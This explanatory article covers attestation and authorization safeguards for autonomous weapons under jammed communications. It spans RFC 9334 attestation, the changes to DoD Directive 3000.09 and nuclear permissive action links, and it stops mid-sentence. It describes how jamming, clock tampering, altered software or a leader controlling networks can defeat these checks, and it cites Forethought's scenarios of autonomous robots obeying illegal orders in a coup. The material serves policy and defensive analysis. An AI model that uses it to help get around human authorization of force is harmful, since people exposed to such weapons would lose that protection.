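# Attestation and authorization checks for weapons that are jammed or out of contact

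## What the checks do, and what is lost with the link

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack a target without further action by a human operator. Drones, missiles and ground vehicles can all have this ability to some degree. Some safeguards depend on a distant server to confirm what software the weapon is running, or on a distant officer to confirm that it may use force. These confirmations normally travel by radio, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Distance or deliberate radio silence can also interrupt the link. These conditions are usually called denied communications, and a safeguard that relies on remote confirmation needs a rule for what the weapon does in them.

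The problem is older than autonomous weapons. Nuclear bombs, missile submarines, web browsers and landmines have all needed checks that work when no reply comes.

### Attestation and authorization

Attestation is evidence that a device gives another party about its hardware and the software it is running. It helps that party judge whether the device is the one that someone approved. Authorization is permission for a weapon to take a class of action, given by someone entitled to give it, and it determines whether the weapon may act now. An approver is a person or body whose consent the weapon needs.

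A weapon can pass either check and fail the other. A drone may have no orders even though its software is untouched, or it may have valid orders but carry altered targeting software. Civilian computing has the same gap. A company that checks the health of laptops before they join its network still wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy one from the same manufacturer.

Authorization can also require several approvers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for turning legal rules into software that machines must obey, describes a class of engagements in which force is authorized only if a separate interlock for each designated officer returns "allow". One compromised component then cannot authorize force by itself. The proposal leaves its detailed application to lethal weapons for a later paper.

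Both checks rely on cryptographic tools, including hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and if the procedure is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so comparing hashes is a quick way to compare programs. The holder of a private key computes a digital signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since.

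A credential is a digitally signed statement that a device can check without contacting the signer. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes a design for offline trust in which signed statements contain everything needed to authenticate them and can travel over untrusted networks or as printed codes. The device must still hold a trust anchor in advance, typically a public key in protected storage, to determine whose signatures to accept.

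Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or approval before it expires. The signature on a revoked credential still passes verification, so notice of the withdrawal has to reach the device separately. The main thing a weapon loses with its link is the ability to receive that notice. It can still compute hashes and check signatures for as long as it has power.

### One attestation, step by step

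*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for attestation over a network. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses the result to decide whether to allow an action.

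Suppose a drone stands on an airfield with a working link to a command post. The drone's computer is the attester, a server at the command post is the verifier, and the component on the drone that enables its weapon is the relying party. One exchange could run as follows:

1. As the drone starts up, a program in read-only memory computes the hash of the next program to run, before that program starts. That program does the same for the operating system, and so on up the chain.
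2. The verifier sends the drone a random number that nobody could have predicted, called a nonce.
3. An isolated part of the drone's computer signs the nonce together with the hashes, using a key that the rest of the software cannot read.
4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with a list of known good values.
5. The verifier signs an attestation result. The relying party checks that signature and applies its own rule, for example that it enables the weapon only on a positive result less than an hour old.

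Attestation depends heavily on the isolation in step 3. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test rig in which a simulated emergency vehicle asks a roadside computer for a green light. The vehicle's controller, a real microcontroller, hashes its own software afresh for every request. It has no protected hardware for this, and the paper notes that software under an attacker's control could report the expected value.

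RFC 9334 describes two ways to deliver the result. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, as an employer might contact a job applicant's university. In the passport model, the attester collects a signed result from the verifier, stores it and presents it later. The passport model suits a weapon that is expected to lose contact, because the weapon can collect the result before launch.

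Birkholz and colleagues list three ways in which the passport process can fail. The evidence may not satisfy the verifier, the result may not satisfy the relying party, or the verifier may be unreachable. The device is assessed only in the first two cases. By default, the relying party treats the attester as non-compliant until it receives an authentic result showing compliance. When the verifier is unreachable, the relying party therefore refuses a sound device just as it would a tampered one. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers small drones in civilian airspace, counts intermittent and lossy channels among the threats to reliable attestation.

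### Showing that evidence is recent

A recording of last month's exchange still contains correct signatures, so correct signatures alone don't show that evidence or an approval is recent rather than replayed. That assurance is called freshness, and RFC 9334 describes three common ways to provide it.

The nonce in the example above is one of them. Because nobody could have known the number in advance, a signature that covers it must be newer than the number. The verifier then needs only its own clock, and checks that

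time of judgment − time the nonce was sent < threshold.

This method shows when the drone signed the evidence, but not when it took the measurements, which may date from start-up hours earlier. More important for a weapon, the method needs a live two-way exchange each time.

A timestamp needs no exchange at the moment of the check. The verifier writes the time into its signed result, and the relying party later checks that

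time of use − time of the result < threshold,

or that the time of use falls before an expiry time in the result itself. A weapon with a passport can do this in complete silence. The weak point moves to the clock. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many of the protected areas inside processors have no clock of their own and would have to take the time from outside, where they cannot trust it. On a weapon with a false clock an expired approval can look current.

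The third way is an epoch marker. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the same standards body, describes a dedicated system called the Epoch Bell that sends these markers to everyone, like ticks of time. A device puts the latest marker into its evidence, and the verifier accepts the evidence if the marker belongs to the current period. Neither needs a clock, and because neither sends a request, a one-way broadcast is enough. But both must receive the marker, and a verifier that misses the current one may be unable to finish its judgment until the parties synchronize again, according to *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026).

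Jamming disrupts the link these checks depend on. RFC 9334 notes that someone who drops the time markers sent to one device keeps it in a past period, and that someone who delays them can make a verifier accept old evidence as fresh, even if an attacker has since taken over the device. Secure transport can reveal dropped or reordered markers but does not stop delays.

All of these methods still need a verifier. Without a link, the weapon carries either a result that the verifier issued earlier or a verifier on board. The methods also can't give certainty about the present, since someone could alter the software a second after the measurement. The relying party's owner decides how old a result can be and still be accepted.

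Even a few seconds' difference in the age of attestation evidence can affect whether a check gives a usable answer. In the experiment by Nikou and colleagues, the roadside computer that grants the green light must itself pass attestation. Its evidence is renewed every two seconds, and the verifier accepts a gap of up to ten seconds. The experiment combined delays measured on the real hardware with 60 simulated situations, which differed in the vehicle's distance and speed and in the age of the evidence. The check gave a usable answer in 46 of the 60 situations when evidence was renewed every two seconds, and in 24 when it was renewed every ten. At 110 km/h and with evidence at its oldest, the vehicle had to make its request 78 metres away with two-second renewal and 323 metres away with ten-second renewal.

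These figures depend on a strict rule that evidence may be no older than the time the vehicle needs to reach the junction. A looser rule would admit more cases. The set of answers the check can give is easier to apply to other systems than the figures are. Besides the usual yes or no, the check can report why it refused: the software failed the test, the evidence was stale, or the decision came too late. For a weapon that has been out of contact for an hour, nearly every refusal would be due to stale evidence, and the people who set the rules would have to decide whether to treat stale evidence from an apparently healthy machine the same way as evidence of tampering.

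### What a silent link can mean

After takeoff, the drone may stop receiving messages for several reasons. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) lists ordinary causes: the drone has flown out of range, a building or hill blocks the signal, an antenna points the wrong way, or some hardware has failed. An enemy may also be jamming the link, the crew may have disconnected the antenna before launch, or an approver may have decided to refuse and so sent nothing. In each case, the weapon's software has the same information, that no valid message has arrived.

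A jammed radio's own count of packets sent can look normal. In 2005 Xu, Trappe and colleagues built four kinds of jammer and tested them on small sensor radios (*The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*). One kind stayed quiet until it sensed a transmission, then interfered with it. With this jammer about a metre away, the sending radio still sent 99 to 100 percent of its packets, but the receiver decoded none.

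No single measurement was enough to identify a jammer. Signal strength and the time a radio waits for a free channel were both inconclusive. The share of packets that arrive could distinguish jamming from a congested network, but not from a radio that had moved away. Xu and colleagues therefore checked a poor delivery rate against signal strength or the radio's location, which removes part of the ambiguity. More recent work still treats detection as a matter of probability. In *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks* (2026), a drone estimates from signal quality how likely it is that interference comes from a hidden jammer rather than a harmless neighbour on the same frequencies. The model assigns one penalty to false alarms and another to missed attacks.

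Even a perfect detector could establish only that someone is transmitting interference, not who or why. A unit that wants to act without its approvers could jam its own weapon, and the detector would correctly report jamming. Disconnecting the antenna would probably make the weapon seem out of range. So if the rules allow a weapon more freedom when it is jammed, anyone who can jam it or imitate jamming can obtain that freedom.

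Cryptography does not solve the problem of distinguishing a refusal from a blocked message, because a signature can authenticate only a message that arrives. Designers could require approvers to send refusals as signed messages, but anyone who can block an approval can also block a refusal.

A weapon's outage tolerance is the longest loss of contact through which it must keep its permission to act. Its refusal delay is the time between an approver's refusal and the moment the weapon can no longer act. As long as someone can block the refusal, no design can guarantee a refusal delay shorter than the outage tolerance, even with better encryption or attestation. Suppose a force requires an outage tolerance of six hours, and an approver refuses just after the last message has got through. If the refusal never arrives, the weapon must keep its permission for six hours, because the silence is identical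 to an outage it is required to tolerate.

### Failing closed, failing open and the always/never problem

A device that cannot complete a check can either refuse the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). RFC 9334 gives a civilian example of failing closed, in which a timer in protected hardware restarts a computer unless fresh attestation results keep arriving.

If a weapon fails closed, an enemy can disarm it by jamming its link, without forging anything. Nikou and colleagues note the same weakness in their traffic light, where flooding the radio channel would not defeat the identity or integrity check but could still deny the green light by delaying the answer. Refusal does limited harm there, because the junction stays safe and the emergency vehicle only loses its priority. A weapon that refuses to fire may have been the defence against an incoming attack, and in a war like the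 one in Ukraine, where jamming is widespread, a force would often lose the use of its weapons this way. Refusing to fire also doesn't settle what the vehicle itself should do. Most drones start some fail-safe routine when they lose the signal, and *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* describes a case where this goes wrong, in which a drone passes behind a tall building, loses contact with its operator, hovers until the battery is empty and crashes.

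Failing open keeps the weapon useful, but then the approval binds only those who leave the link alone.

Nuclear planners call this conflict the always/never problem. Arceneaux, in an essay on nuclear command and strategic stability, writes that the weapons should always launch when ordered and never without proper authorization. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a demand for civilian control, which is stricter for nuclear weapons than for any others. Measures that serve one of these aims often damage another.

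One way the United States prepared for cut communications was pre-delegation, in which the president gives commanders authority in advance, under stated conditions. Instructions under a 1957 authorization by President Eisenhower allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. Up to seven senior commanders held this authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The case for pre-delegation is that an enemy gains much less from killing the president or cutting the lines if commanders already have their orders, and that it costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive any attack.

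One objection to pre-delegation is that a commander could abuse it. If the authority is to work with all contact lost, launch cannot depend on a code kept in Washington, so the commander needs everything that a legitimate launch order requires. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander must be able to make an unauthorized use look authorized to everyone further down the chain. Pre-delegation thus favours "always" and relies on the commander's integrity to prevent unauthorized use. Arceneaux argues that delegation to lower-level commanders early in a crisis also endangers strategic stability between states.

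A pre-loaded approval is the closest software equivalent to the nuclear precedent. It is an authorization placed on the weapon before launch, with its scope limited by target, place, time or number of uses. Software can enforce these limits without depending on an officer's restraint, which is an advantage over the nuclear case. But the two share another weakness, since Feaver and Geers observe that it is hard to say in advance what one would want done in circumstances one can barely imagine. A narrow scope may leave the weapon useless when the battle moves, and a wide one can cover attacks that the approver never considered.

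### The enemy, the unit and the leader

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is trying to get around the check. An enemy can control the radio environment and may capture a weapon, but normally starts without valid credentials. Causing the check to block the weapon may be enough for the enemy.

A unit acting without orders has physical access to the weapon, including its antenna and perhaps its clock. It may also hold a genuine approval from an earlier mission, or one broader than it needed. The device therefore has to resist its own user. RFC 9334 states that in many cases, such as mobile phones, the user or owner must not be able to extract the signing keys. For the highest level of protection, it suggests specialized hardware that withstands physical attacks on the chip.

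A leader may be able to bypass the other approvers without breaking the system's security. In RFC 9334, each policy has an owner, who is authorized to set the rules by which a verifier judges evidence or a relying party acts on results. An attacker who can change those rules defeats the process. A head of state or a senior commander may have the legal power to order the change, or to replace an approver who refuses. A secure chip cannot prevent this, so the protection depends on whether the keys and policies are controlled by people the leader cannot command.

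Forethought, a research organisation, has made the fullest argument for taking this third party seriously. Its *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators have needed other people. A coup requires the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, where various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. If autonomous systems that obey one person replace the soldiers, no soldiers are left to refuse. This could happen without automating the whole force, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep the rest from intervening.

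The report describes four routes. A flawed command structure may give one person's orders too much weight, developers may have built a secret loyalty into the systems, someone may hack the systems, or a group may secretly build its own force. Authorization checks address the first route most directly. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, and the robots go on to obey some illegal orders.

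Forethought accepts that armed forces are careful about command, but argues that a crisis or a rival's progress could rush them into buying such machines. It adds that a head of state is often the formal commander-in-chief and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. The argument depends on widespread use of fully autonomous forces and on AI far more capable than what existed when the report appeared in April 2025. A harder objection is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this for many of them, but answers that removing them takes effort and alerts other powerful people, and that some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

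It proposes that no single individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or would need approval from several high-ranking officials, possibly with a judicial veto. The later policy list from Forethought includes multi-party authorization, geofencing (limits in the weapon's software on where it may operate) and a cap on the autonomous force that any one human can command. It offers these as ideas to develop, to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition. It also notes that only a Defense Department directive currently governs these weapons in the United States, and that the government could rescind it at any time.

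The three measures depend on the link to different degrees. A weapon can enforce a geofence alone if it can reliably find its position, though satellite navigation can also be jammed. A cap needs a count across many weapons, which no weapon can keep while it is cut off. The people who issue approvals could keep the count instead, by limiting how many are valid at one time. Multi-party authorization depends on the link most, because each additional approver adds a message that has to get through. A force that finds this intolerable will be tempted to write an exception for jamming. In a coup, the leader may well control the networks that carry the approvers' replies, and could then use the exception to get around a refusal by shutting down the link.

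## Drones that finish an attack after jamming, and the US rule on lost communications

Both armies in Ukraine use first-person-view drones, small aircraft that carry a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot watches live video and steers the drone into its target. The radio link that carries the commands and video tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to any jammer protecting the target. Developers have therefore built drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch and finish an attack after the pilot has lost contact. A Pentagon directive governs how much US weapons of this kind may do on their own.

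### From lock to impact

An attack with automated terminal guidance usually runs as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone by video and finds a vehicle.
2. The pilot places a frame over the vehicle on the screen and confirms the choice. This is the lock.
3. Software on the drone stores the vehicle's appearance and searches each new video image for the best match.
4. The software turns the vehicle's position in the image into steering commands, so the drone keeps heading for it even if it moves.
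5. The link fails. Steps 3 and 4 continue until impact, because the camera, computer and motors are all on board.

The lock is the authorization. It reaches the drone while the link still works, covers one vehicle and lasts for the rest of the flight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law has advertised a module that takes over for about the last 500 metres, and the drone software company Auterion has put the distance at about one kilometre. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and a kilometre in 36. If jamming begins just after the lock, nobody can call off the attack during that time, so the refusal delay is also 18 or 36 seconds.

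Watling and Reynolds, of the British defence think tank RUSI, reported in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Russia had about one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, usually some 7 kilometres behind the line, and that Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), they estimated that jamming and other causes kept 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones from reaching their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill.

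*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) estimates that automated guidance raised drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and crews may save their better drones for easier or more valuable targets, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Jamming and guidance have both changed since then.

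The software can also lose its target. A tracker follows one patch of the image and may fail when the vehicle passes behind smoke or a tree. Some systems add a detector, which recognises a class of object such as tanks, to find the vehicle again. But the detector may find a different tank nearby, and without a link the pilot cannot correct the mistake.

### Keeping the link, or destroying the drone

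A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries commands and video as light, so radio jamming does not affect it. Spools of 10 to 20 kilometres were common by 2025. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at almost any moment, so the refusal delay is little more than the pilot's reaction time.

The spool's weight reduces the explosives or batteries the drone can carry, and the cable's length limits its range. The cable can also snag or break, leaving the drone out of contact as jamming would, so its designers still need a rule for what it does then. The cable connects the drone only to its pilot. If a distant officer has to approve the attack, the approval still has to reach the pilot by another route, which the enemy may be able to jam.

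Other designs limit what happens after the link fails. A timer on the drone restarts with every valid message and sets off the charge if none arrives over the uplink for too long. This keeps the drone and any keys stored on it out of enemy hands. It also limits how long an outage the drone can survive.

A self-destruct timer can stop an attack only if it runs out before the drone hits its target. A two-minute timer would not stop a drone that hits 18 seconds after locking on. A ten-second timer would, but the enemy could then destroy any drone that had one by jamming it for ten seconds, and the explosion might hurt people below. Self-destruction is therefore more useful for preventing capture and for stopping drones that wander for a long time than for letting an approver stop an attack that has already begun.

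### The lost-communications rule of 2012

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon and requires a senior review of proposals for one unless an exemption applies. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and never uses the phrase "human in the loop".

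The classification depends on who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon does not need an operator to select the target. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact. A drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle the operator has locked onto is therefore semi-autonomous, even though no human controls it for the last 500 metres.

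The department added a jamming rule under which semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms "must be designed such that, in the event of degraded or lost communications", they do not pick and attack anything that an authorized human operator had not already selected. The rule does not stop a weapon from finishing an attack on a target the operator had already selected. It sets no time limit, so a selection remains valid for as long as the engagement stays within what the commander intended.

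The rule was more a condition for normal procurement than a ban. A weapon designed to pick new targets when jammed did not meet that condition, so three senior officials had to approve it before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense made only administrative changes when it amended the directive in 2017, and the rule stayed the same.

### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the sentence on lost communications. The change attracted little notice. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the new version, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, went through the new text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) but does not comment on the missing sentence.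 Human Rights Watch's critical *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) does not comment on it either.

They may have passed over it because the definitions still have most of the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one intended to attack only targets an operator has selected. The 2023 text also exempts such a weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function autonomously. A drone built to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review, as it did under the 2012 rule.

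The 2012 rule applied to how the weapon behaved when the link failed, whatever the designer intended, whereas the 2023 classification depends on what the weapon is intended to do. If a drone's detector sometimes jumps to a second tank after the tracker loses the first, the drone can keep its semi-autonomous label under the 2023 version, because nobody intended this as an autonomous mode. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent the drone from switching targets this way under jamming.

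The Department of Defense now covers such a case under its general rules on failure, which list jamming and degraded communications among the causes and require designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failure. A new passage explains this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This replaces a specific prohibition with a question of degree, to be settled in testing.

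Deleting that sentence also removed the word "authorized". The remaining definition requires that "an operator" has selected the target, and an operator is simply a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Human Rights Watch noticed a related change. The 2012 text called for weapons robust enough to avoid "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", but the 2023 version of that passage omits the phrase. A Pentagon official said the department removed it for technical accuracy, because people had asked how "control" differed from "judgment". Another paragraph still requires protection against unauthorized parties who interfere with a weapon.

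The new text is stricter in one respect. The old text required a weapon to complete its attack within a timeframe consistent with the commander's intentions, and the new one adds a geographic area and other operational limits. If the weapon cannot stay within them, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. A jammed weapon cannot obtain input, so it must end the engagement. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and space. This works as a fail-closed rule for lost communications, but it takes effect only when the weapon reaches one of its limits and does not specify which targets the weapon may attack before then. Commanders can load such limits before launch as maps and time windows.

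### One vehicle, a column and a valley

How much a semi-autonomous weapon may do after losing its link depends mainly on the meaning of "specific target group". The 2012 directive left the term undefined. The 2023 directive defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, which excludes a general class of targets or a particular type, such as one model of tank. Scharre considers this the new directive's most significant clarification, because the undefined term had caused considerable confusion about where autonomy begins.

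If a drone's pilot locked on to one vehicle before jamming began, the drone may finish the attack under either version of the rule. The only difficulty is whether it is still following the same vehicle. The definition of "semi-autonomous" allows for some uncertainty about this. It includes "fire and forget" missiles even when they lock on after launch, provided that crews follow procedures that maximize the probability that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile that hits the wrong vehicle can therefore still count as semi-autonomous.

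Suppose the pilot sees a column of eight tanks on a road and gives the instruction "any tank in this column". The column is a particular formation, so the pilot has selected a specific target group, and the software may choose among the eight tanks after the link fails. This widens the approval, because the software decides which crew to attack.

The column may also change while the drone is out of contact. Two tanks may turn off into a village, or an ambulance may pull in among the other vehicles. The directive gives no rule for when a changed column stops being the one the operator selected. The missing rule hardly matters after 30 seconds without contact, but after 40 minutes the software may be comparing a stored formation with whatever vehicles it finds on the road.

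The instruction "any tank in this valley" is different because it specifies a type of target and a place. The operator may not have seen any tanks there, and the instruction would cover one that arrives an hour later. Under the 2023 definition, these tanks are not a specific target group, so a weapon designed to carry out the instruction is autonomous. Under the 2012 text, a developer could at least have argued that the tanks in a valley formed a group.

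The legal class changes again if the operator has seen five tanks standing in the valley and selected those five, because it depends on whether a person picked out a discrete group beforehand. An observer could not tell this from the attack, since the drone might fly the same route and hit the same tank either way. The order might also sound the same over the radio.

### When the weapon is classed as autonomous

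The valley weapon is allowed, but unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that the weapon stays within its limits on time and area, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the protection against tampering, the legal review, and the results of tests under realistic enemy action.

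If the officials approve the weapon, it may choose targets that no operator has seen, with or without a link. They have accepted a kind of behaviour in advance, so no one has to approve each attack. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its targets or the enemy countermeasures its designers expect, including jamming, differ substantially from those the officials considered. This could happen often in a war where both sides keep changing their jamming methods.

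Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. Scharre notes that the 2012 version required people to be at the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version lets them supervise it over a network, which is a weakness because the link can be lost.

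The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and stop an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Since the directive includes jamming among the causes of failure, a strict reading would require this ability even when the network is down. A remote operator cannot have it unless the weapon stops by itself when contact is lost. The directive does not state this, and a designer could read the requirement as met by a stop button that works under normal conditions.

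The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the reviewing officials had to request the waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Under the 2023 text, as Scharre observes, any one of them can request it. The 2023 waiver clause also omits the exception for the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of new weapons.

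It is hard to say how strict the review is in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. Asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual systems. The lack of reviews up to 2019 could mean that the department avoided autonomous weapons, or that developers kept their designs in the exempt categories.

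### No check on the weapon itself

None of these rules requires a weapon to verify that an operator made a selection. The directive calls for cybersecurity, protection against tampering, clear controls and technology that staff can audit, but not for a signed record of the selection or a component that prevents the charge from being armed without one. The closest thing to proof is a document in the procurement file. Since 2023, acquisition rules have had to require staff to record why a weapon doesn't need senior review, which Scharre compares to adding a box to tick.

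On a typical drone, the lock is probably a value in the computer's memory. Altered software could set that value without a pilot, and the drone would then behave as if someone had selected the target. Attestation before launch could detect the altered software. A signed selection could add a second check, because the release mechanism would arm only after verifying a credential from the pilot's station. The signature would prove only that someone with the station's key had selected something. The tracker would still have to link the signed image to the vehicle in front of the camera.

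An enemy therefore has no secret to steal that would get around the rule, and little reason to try, because it gains more by jamming the drone before it locks on or by breaking the lock with smoke or a decoy. A unit willing to disobey the rule could get around it more easily. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in use. For these weapons, changing a setting may be enough to widen the target from "this column" to "any tank in this valley". The directive bars senior commanders from using or modifying a weapon outside its approved category, and relies on them to make their units comply. Records could later help show whether a human was in control, but they would not stop the attack.

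A government faces even fewer obstacles. The deputy secretary who can waive the review is a political appointee, and the directive applies only to the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the CIA, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control. A leader might therefore be able to use such weapons at home without violating the directive.

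### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a revision. His memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security described the update as pending in July, but the deadline was 3 September, so a newer text may since have replaced the 2023 wording.

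Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the pace in a letter to the defense secretary, asking how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was worried about unintended harm to Americans and allies. For lost communications, testing matters at least as much as the policy's wording, because the 2023 text relies on tests to show how often a jammed weapon strikes something nobody selected.

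Other decisions that year pointed towards fewer restraints. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. A congressional watchdog also found in October that military AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

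The revision could also change what counts as a weapon. CSIS argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike as a separate weapon system. At present, a drone still counts as semi-autonomous if software suggests its target and an operator confirms it seconds later. A rule about what the drone does after losing contact does not cover how that target was chosen.

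### Whether approval for each attack can survive jamming

One argument against requiring human approval for each attack is that a pilot can approve a target only while the link works and the target is in view. If jamming reaches several kilometres and the software can lock on from one kilometre at most, many drones will lose contact before there is a target to approve. The requirement would then let the enemy protect its vehicles with a jamming transmitter. The Department of Defense accepts part of this reasoning when it states that minimizing failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

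A force can often keep its link to a drone despite jamming, which weakens the claim that jamming leaves no alternative to letting the weapon choose. Fibre-optic drones stay connected under heavy jamming, and relay aircraft or a change of frequency can help radio-controlled ones. None of these methods works everywhere, since cable limits a drone's range and relay aircraft are themselves targets.

Another response is to accept that the attack will be lost. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and attack without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that in those cases, never engaging may be the appropriate result. The consequences of not engaging depend on the mission. If a drone turns back from a tank, another can try later, but a defensive weapon may get no second chance. The directive's exemption for defence against equipment roughly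 matches this distinction.

The hit rates from Ukraine are evidence for letting a weapon finish an approved attack, since most of the gain that Bondar describes is available to a drone whose pilot chose the target before losing contact. They are weaker evidence for removing human selection, because they show little about how well a weapon would choose for itself among tanks, tractors and ambulances in a valley that no operator has looked at. A force that wants weapons to choose their own targets needs separate evidence from tests in which the link fails before the weapon locks onto a target.

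## Nuclear bombs locked by code: permissive action links

The Pentagon's rules on jammed drones depend on people following them, but American nuclear weapons also have a physical lock. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch inside the weapon that leaves a gap in the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. The code is kept elsewhere and someone must bring it or send it to the crew, so the weapon itself never has to contact a verifier.

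A PAL provides no attestation, and its code carries much less information than a signed credential. The code contains no date, target or name, so the lock opens for anyone who enters it until someone changes the code. Evidence that an order came from the president is sent separately, and crews authenticate it by other means, so a crew can have a genuine order without the code, or the reverse.

### Weapons on allied runways

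In the late 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons with NATO allies. It kept formal custody of them, but allied forces owned many of the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them. In 1960 members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the sites. On one runway they found an aircraft with fully operational nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry told the visitors he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

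The committee also worried about coups. In a declassified memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), committee staff called this "a real threat in Turkey", where the army had seized power that year. The staff had heard that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, twice almost ordered all the weapons out of the country, though Norstad denied it.

Agnew already knew of a device that might help. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how engineers at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, had developed a switch to prevent accidents. Missile warheads could use sensors that kept the warhead safe until they detected the conditions of flight. Demolition charges never fly, so the engineers built a switch that responded to a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Agnew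 saw that if only Americans had the right series, an ally could have the bomb on its aircraft and still be unable to use it.

Many in the armed forces did not want the switch. Three high-level committees studied it in 1961, and some opposed any added hardware because their members thought guards and procedures were enough. The services also had the name changed from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link.

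President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims in order of difficulty:

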